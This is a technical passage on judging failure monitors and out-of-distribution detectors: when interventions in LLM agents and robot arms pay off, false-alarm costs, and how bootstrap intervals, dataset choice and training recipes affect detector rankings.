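Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict when an agent was about to fail. The model reached an AUROC of 0.936 on new tasks. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. These interventions cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64.0 percent to between 34.7 and 38.5 percent, and did not improve another's.

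Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89 percent of the time, with r about 12 percent and d about 56 percent. These values put the threshold at 82 percent, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the success rate rose by 2.8 points with the warning. Vasudev and colleagues suggest running such a pilot, with 50 tasks, before installing a monitor. At an 11 percent success rate, however, one run of 50 tasks contains only about five successes, which is very few for estimating d.

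Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did a similar analysis for robots. They simulated a robot arm that moves objects, controlled by one of two models that take camera images and a written instruction as input. An alarm stops the attempt, and the robot starts again after the scene is reset. The analysis measures losses in resets and counts the time taken by a typical successful attempt as 0.1 resets.

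One example shows why false alarms matter so much here. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail when nobody intervenes. The monitor stops about 121 of these, on average 87 steps before the time limit, which saves about as much time as 11 resets take. But it also interrupts 7.25 percent of the successful attempts, or about 63. Because the robot has to begin again, each interruption loses as much time as about 1.24 resets, for a total of about 78. The monitor would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate were below 1.01 percent. Even a detector that stopped every failing attempt at the first step would need a false-alarm rate below about 3.3 percent.

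This limit depends on how often the robot fails. For a deliberately weakened model that failed in 87 of 150 attempts, the limit was about 10 percent. The robots in *OGAM* had false-stop rates of 3 to 5 percent, and their models failed on 8 to 52 percent of reworded instructions. A false-stop rate that is worthwhile for one of these models could therefore be too high for another.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared their monitors with a reference on five standard measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the 75 results favoured the monitor. But on cost, none of 15 comparisons showed a monitor to be better than never intervening. Some monitors beat random alarms raised at the same rate, but so did one whose score the researchers had deliberately reversed, so beating random alarms is too weak a test.

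The alarms also tended to come late. For each failed attempt, the researchers restored the simulation at many points and reran it to find the last point from which the robot would still succeed at least half the time. Of one model's 66 failures, only 14 had such a point if the robot carried on as before, and 34 did if it could also use a scripted recovery movement. When the robot carried on as before, the typical last point was step 44. One monitor's average alarm on failures came at step 133. Random alarms were late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures too, so a late alarm alone doesn't prove that a monitor is worse than chance.

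The calculation counts only lost time and a reset as harm from a failure. Suppose a failure also causes damage, and stopping the attempt at the alarm prevents it. By the same formula, the monitor in the example would break even if the damage were equivalent to about 0.6 resets. Dropping a toy block may never do that much damage, but dropping glass could easily do more. The result applies to these simulated tasks and assumed values rather than to robots in general.

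### Running the test on an agent

1. Fix the length of an episode and the highest tolerable share of normal episodes with a false alarm. Collect clean episodes that played no part in fitting the detector, and set the threshold from the highest score in each.
2. Apply faults while the agent is running if they would change its actions. Vary their starting point, severity and length, and include some that last only a few steps.
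3. Pair each faulty episode with a clean one that has the same random seed, and compare scores at the same step. Run the null test on clean episodes as well.
4. Check whether episode length or the step number alone predicts the label.
5. Give all detectors the same per-episode false-alarm rate before comparing their delays. Report the share of faults missed, and count each miss as the longest possible delay.
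6. Find out how late a response can still work, and report the share of alarms that come before that point.
7. Let the alarm trigger the real response, and calculate the score for several costs of help and of failure. Compare it with never asking, always asking, asking at random at the same rate, and asking at a fixed step.
8. Repeat the test with separately trained agents and with tools, tasks or environments that the detector has not seen.

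## Judging whether one detector is better than another

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 95.3 percent for a new detector and 95.0 percent for an older one. The new detector may be better, but the gap could also come from the test images, the outlier datasets or the network the researchers happened to use.

A different sample of images from the same datasets would change both AUROCs slightly, while a different outlier dataset can change them by many points. Retraining the same network from a new random start gives it different weights, which change its detectors' scores. A different training recipe (the image alterations, loss function and schedule) changes the network even more. Rankings also change with the outliers used for tuning and with the cleaning of the test data, as Mondal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found. To measure the effect of any one of these factors, researchers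 have to vary it and repeat the test.

### An interval for the difference

The variation due to test images is the easiest to estimate, because it needs no new data or training. In a paired bootstrap, the evaluator repeatedly draws new samples from the existing test images and scores both detectors on each sample:

1. Score every test image with both detectors.
2. From the n ID images, draw n at random with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all. Do the same with the outliers.
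3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times and sort the differences. The middle 95 percent of them form the interval.

We can compare two detectors, A and B, on the ten images from the earlier AUROC example. Detector A gives them the same scores as before.

| | Scores of the five ID images | Scores of the five OOD images | AUROC |
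|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Detector B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.92 |

B's advantage comes entirely from the last ID image, which A ranks above two outliers and B ranks below them. The 38 percent of samples that leave out that image or both outliers show no difference between the detectors. Some samples include the image several times and show a large difference. The 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.32, so ten images are too few to establish that B is better.

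With 10,000 ID images and 10,000 outliers, the interval is much narrower. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 95 percent has a standard error (typical sampling error) of about 0.14 points. Detectors that use the same network tend to do badly on the same images, so their errors partly cancel when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the paired interval for the 0.3-point gap is 0.1 to 0.5 points, compared with −0.1 to 0.7 if the detectors are treated as independent.

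### Thousands of images, three kinds of outlier

That interval accounts only for the variation from drawing different images from the same datasets. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a standard bound for error rates that has the same limit. With probability 1 − δ, an error rate measured on T inputs is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2T)) of the true rate. For 10,000 inputs and 95 percent probability, that is 1.4 points. The "true rate" is the rate on the source that supplied the test inputs, so more images from that source give no information about other sources.

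Suppose a new detector beats an old one by 3 points on textures and 1 point on scenes, but loses by 1 point on house numbers, with 10,000 images in each set. The average gain is 1 point, and a bootstrap over images might give a 95 percent interval of 0.9 to 1.1. To allow for other kinds of outlier, the evaluator can resample the datasets as well. The chance of drawing house numbers all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent, and the chance of drawing textures all three times is the same. Both are more than the 2.5 percent that the interval cuts off at each end, so it now runs from −1 to 3 points. Even this interval is optimistic, because researchers don't pick outlier datasets at random.

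Counting wins has the same weakness. If two detectors were equally good and each dataset were a coin toss, one of them would win on all three datasets a quarter of the time. The chance of one detector winning on every dataset falls below 5 percent only when there are at least six datasets.

### Four detectors on 16 dataset pairs

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether published rankings hold up. They trained ResNet-34 networks in a standard way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and paired these training sets with seven outlier datasets. Excluding pairs with many shared classes left 16. They compared the softmax baseline, ODIN, Mahalanobis and their own method, POD, which measures an image's average distance to 20 training images of the nearest class. None of the four methods used outliers for tuning.

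Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline on 14 of the 16 pairs, and beat ODIN and POD on 12 each, so no detector won everywhere. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 pairs, and the detector that won most pairs changed in four of the six match-ups. They attribute Mahalanobis's worse results to its need to estimate how the network's features vary together, which takes many images. The classifiers were also much weaker, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 down from 79 to 37 percent.

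They also built two artificial datasets of points on a plane to show why neither family of detectors can always win.

- In one dataset, the outliers lie beyond one ID class, far from the line that separates the two classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, so the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0, while a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training point scores 100 percent.
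- In the other, the outliers lie between the classes, where the classifier is unsure, and a few stray ID points lie close to them. The softmax baseline scores 100 percent and the distance detector 32.5. Averaging the distance over each class before taking the nearest class raises the second figure to 100.

The win counts need some care because each AUROC is an average of three runs with no reported spread. Half of Mahalanobis's 12 wins over POD came with SVHN as the ID data, where it led by at most 0.2 points.

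### Mean, worst case and rank

The results of Tajwar and colleagues also show that the choice of summary can determine which detector ranks first. The next table gives AUROCs for their CIFAR-100 classifier.

| Outliers | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| STL-10 | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| SVHN | 81.2% | 88.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| LSUN | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Mean | 81.5% | 82.3% |
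| Worst case | 78.5% | 75.3% |

Mahalanobis has the better mean across these five kinds of outlier, but ODIN has the better worst case. An operator who expects an even mixture of the five should choose Mahalanobis. One who doesn't know what to expect, and for whom a poor result on any kind would be serious, has a reason to choose ODIN.

The mean depends heavily on which datasets are included. Without SVHN, ODIN would lead by 81.5 to 80.9. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, so including both counts nearly the same outliers twice.

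A detector's worst-case score depends on a single dataset, so contamination or a small sample in that dataset can determine it. Adding datasets can lower this score but never raise it, so it is unfair to compare the worst case of a detector tested on ten datasets with that of one tested on three.

Ranks give easy and hard datasets equal weight, but they discard the size of each gap. ODIN beat the softmax baseline on 14 of 16 pairs, but its wins were small, so the mean AUROCs were 88.5 and 88.4 percent. ODIN's worst AUROC, on celebrity faces with a CIFAR-10 classifier, was 67.6 percent, compared with 74.3 for the baseline. The win count clearly favours ODIN, the mean favours neither detector, and the worst case favours the baseline.

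### One network design, 56 training recipes

Tajwar and colleagues used one network design and one way of training it. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the design fixed and varied the training. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. The training methods included blending images, adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network) and training for longer. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, with eight outlier sets in four categories: near, far, extreme and synthetic.

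An analysis of variance then divided the variation among all the AUROCs into shares for each cause. The category of outlier accounted for 34 percent. The next largest share, 21 percent, came from the interaction between network and detector, meaning that a detector did well with some networks and badly with others. This was far more than the share of either the network or the detector alone. The shares depend on what the test includes. Without near outliers, on which all the detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to 33 percent.

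Krumpl and colleagues ranked all 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations much as ASH does, had the best average rank, 5.15, with a 95 percent interval of 4.08 to 6.22. GRAM averaged 6.54, with an interval of 5.84 to 7.24. The widths imply that SCALE's rank typically varied by about four places from one network to another, and GRAM's by about two and a half. An operator with an unusual network could therefore reasonably prefer GRAM.

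Several leading detectors, including SCALE, ASH and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the ordinary ResNet-50, the network researchers usually develop detectors on. These methods rely on activation patterns that newer training recipes change. For example, blending training images narrows the range of the classifier's largest raw outputs and makes ID images and outliers overlap more.

A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee better detection either. Averaged over detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76 percent, the accuracy of the ordinary network (rank correlation 0.38), and fell very slightly with accuracy above that (−0.08).

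Some papers remove misclassified ID images from the test, which can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. When the test included only correctly classified ID images, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 90.7 percent and KNN had 89.1 percent. When it included only misclassified ID images, the baseline had 67.7 percent and KNN had 84.0 percent. KNN scored 87.9 percent on all the images together, which implies that about 23 percent of the ID images were misclassified. With that share, the baseline would score about 85 percent, below KNN.

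The 56 networks are not a random sample of the networks in use, and many were adversarially trained at different strengths. They also share one design, though the study includes a preliminary check on vision transformers. The results are good evidence that a ranking of detectors on one network may not hold for another, but weaker evidence about which detector is best in general.

### The number of training classes

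Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, examined whether the ranking of detectors changes as the number of classes grows. They trained a small image network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into its 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They scored detectors by AURC and a variant, AUGRC, which measures accepted errors as a share of all inputs.

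They ranked the detectors within each test and checked whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. They then compared every pair of detectors, correcting for the large number of comparisons, and grouped those that did not differ significantly. This gave a set of joint winners for each condition.

On VGG-13 with near outliers, the energy score and Max-Logit were usually among the best detectors. With more classes and more distant outliers, methods based on the geometry of the features did better, such as fDBD, which estimates the distance to the boundary between classes. On the vision transformer, other methods did best, including GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients.

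Monte Carlo dropout showed the clearest trend. It switches off random parts of the network and averages the results, here over 50 passes. The table counts the tests on which the best score with dropout beat the best score without it. Each row covers nine tests, one on the classifier's ordinary mistakes and eight on outlier sets.

| Training data | Classes | Dropout better, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
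| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, broader classes | 20 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 9 |

The datasets differ in more than class count, so the apparent effect of class count may have another cause. For example, CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images per class as Tiny ImageNet. The two middle rows are the closest to a controlled comparison because their images come from the same collection, and between them a fivefold increase in classes left the count unchanged. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as 163.4 against 163.5 for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as outliers.

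*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a smaller test on brain recordings, compares classifiers trained on two and on three classes, with mixed results. On one dataset, the energy score detected outliers significantly better with two classes. On another, the energy score, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of networks all did significantly better with three. A third dataset showed no significant differences. The evidence supports testing a detector with the number of classes it will be used with, but it doesn't yet support a rule for predicting which detector will do best.

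### What a plus-or-minus figure measures

Papers often report a ± value without saying what varied. For near outliers with CIFAR-10, *RankOOD* (2025) lists an AUROC of 88.03 ± 0.25 for the softmax baseline and 88.09 ± 0.31 for temperature scaling, one of ODIN's two steps. The baseline's average matches the one in OpenOOD v1.5, which comes from three training runs, so its ± value is probably the standard deviation across those runs.

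If the ± values are standard deviations over three runs, a value of 0.25 gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.6 points either way, ten times the gap between the two detectors. FPR95 is noisier, at 48.17 ± 3.92 for the baseline and 50.96 ± 4.32 for temperature scaling, and it ranks them in the opposite order. Results for each network would help more than separate averages, because a reader could then subtract one detector's score from the other's on the same network.

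| Figure | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Paired bootstrap interval, 0.1 to 0.5 points | Test images | Datasets, network, recipe |
| 88.03 ± 0.25 in *RankOOD* | Probably the training run | Datasets, recipe |
| Average rank of 5.15, interval 4.08 to 6.22, for SCALE | Training recipe | Outlier sets, network design |

Repeating a test doesn't show whether its result holds on other benchmarks. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) averaged five independent runs and found that outlier exposure did best on the standard small benchmarks. It did poorly on their larger benchmark. Like Zhang and colleagues, they attribute much of its success to training outliers that resembled the test outliers.

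### Cross-validation for detectors

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts and let each part serve as the test set in turn. Ordinary cross-validation would put images of the same outlier class in both training and test data. DCV-ROOD, the proposal by Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the two kinds of data differently:

1. Divide the ID images into, say, five parts, each with the same proportions of the classes.
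2. Divide the outlier classes into five groups, with all images of a class in one group.
3. Train on four ID parts. If the detector also trains on outliers, give it the four matching groups.
4. Test on the remaining part and group, then repeat until each has had a turn, and average the results.

For a dataset with broad and narrow classes, they also choose the outliers within each broad class. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes of five narrow ones. Taking two of every five as outliers leaves 60 ID classes and 40 outlier classes. Every outlier is then similar to some ID classes, which makes the test harder than separating birds from dogs. They intend each test group to contain outliers from every broad class, but this is possible only if there are no more groups than outlier classes per broad class, which here means at most two groups.

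The DCV-ROOD paper first compared detectors in a larger set of experiments and recorded which differences were statistically significant. It then measured how often DCV-ROOD reached the same conclusions, on a scale where 10 means complete agreement. The highest score was 9.86. This is encouraging for a procedure that needs fewer experiments, but it is only the best case, and agreement with a reference built from familiar image collections is no evidence about new kinds of outlier.

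The spread across the five rounds is also a poor measure of uncertainty, because any two training sets share three-quarters of their ID images. DCV-ROOD still allows a leak of the third grade if a detector trains on outliers from the same collection as the test outliers.

### Reading a claim of 98 percent

Suppose a paper states that its detector "reaches an AUROC of 98 percent, state of the art" with a CIFAR-10 classifier, and that the best earlier detector reached 97.7 percent. The table lists questions about this claim in a useful order, with invented answers. The early questions help establish what the 98 percent measures, so there is little point in examining the 0.3-point lead before answering them.

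| Question | Invented answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| What should the detector flag? | New classes; the test leaves out photographs that the classifier gets wrong | The figure is no guide to catching the classifier's mistakes |
| Which outliers are in the average? | Three very different datasets at 99.5 percent each, and one similar dataset at 93.5 | For inputs that resemble the training classes, the relevant figure is 93.5 |
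| What did the researchers tune on? | Other images from the same four datasets | The figure applies to outliers known in advance and is probably too high for others |
| Where does the 97.7 come from? | An earlier paper with a different network | The 0.3-point lead may come from the network, so both detectors need a test on the same one |
| How large is the lead on the same networks? | +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1 points on three networks | The average lead is 0.1, with an interval of −0.6 to 0.8, so neither detector is clearly better |
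| Which recipes did they try? | One | Even a clear lead would apply only to networks trained that way |
| How many outliers does it miss at a fixed threshold? | About 31 percent of the similar dataset, at 5 percent false alarms | The operator has to decide whether these error rates are acceptable |
| How rare are outliers in use? | One input in 1,000, all of the similar kind | Only about 1.4 percent of alarms are correct |

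The paper's evidence shows only that, on one kind of network and with outliers known in advance, the detector performs about as well as the best earlier one. It separates very different images from the training images almost perfectly, but at an ordinary threshold it misses nearly a third of similar ones. Calling it "state of the art" would require a lead that holds across networks and on outliers not used for tuning.

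A report that compares detectors should state at least the following:

- the ID and outlier datasets, with the number of images in each, and whether the test includes ID images that the classifier gets wrong
- the network, its training recipe and accuracy, and the number of separately trained copies
- the data used for tuning and for setting the threshold, and the number of settings tried for each detector
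- the AUROC for each outlier dataset, as well as the mean and the worst case
- the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for each dataset at one threshold chosen without the test outliers
- results for the rival detectors on the same networks and images, with a paired interval for each difference
- what varied to produce every ± figure, and how many times
- the expected base rate, if the report recommends the detector for a particular use, and the precision at that rate
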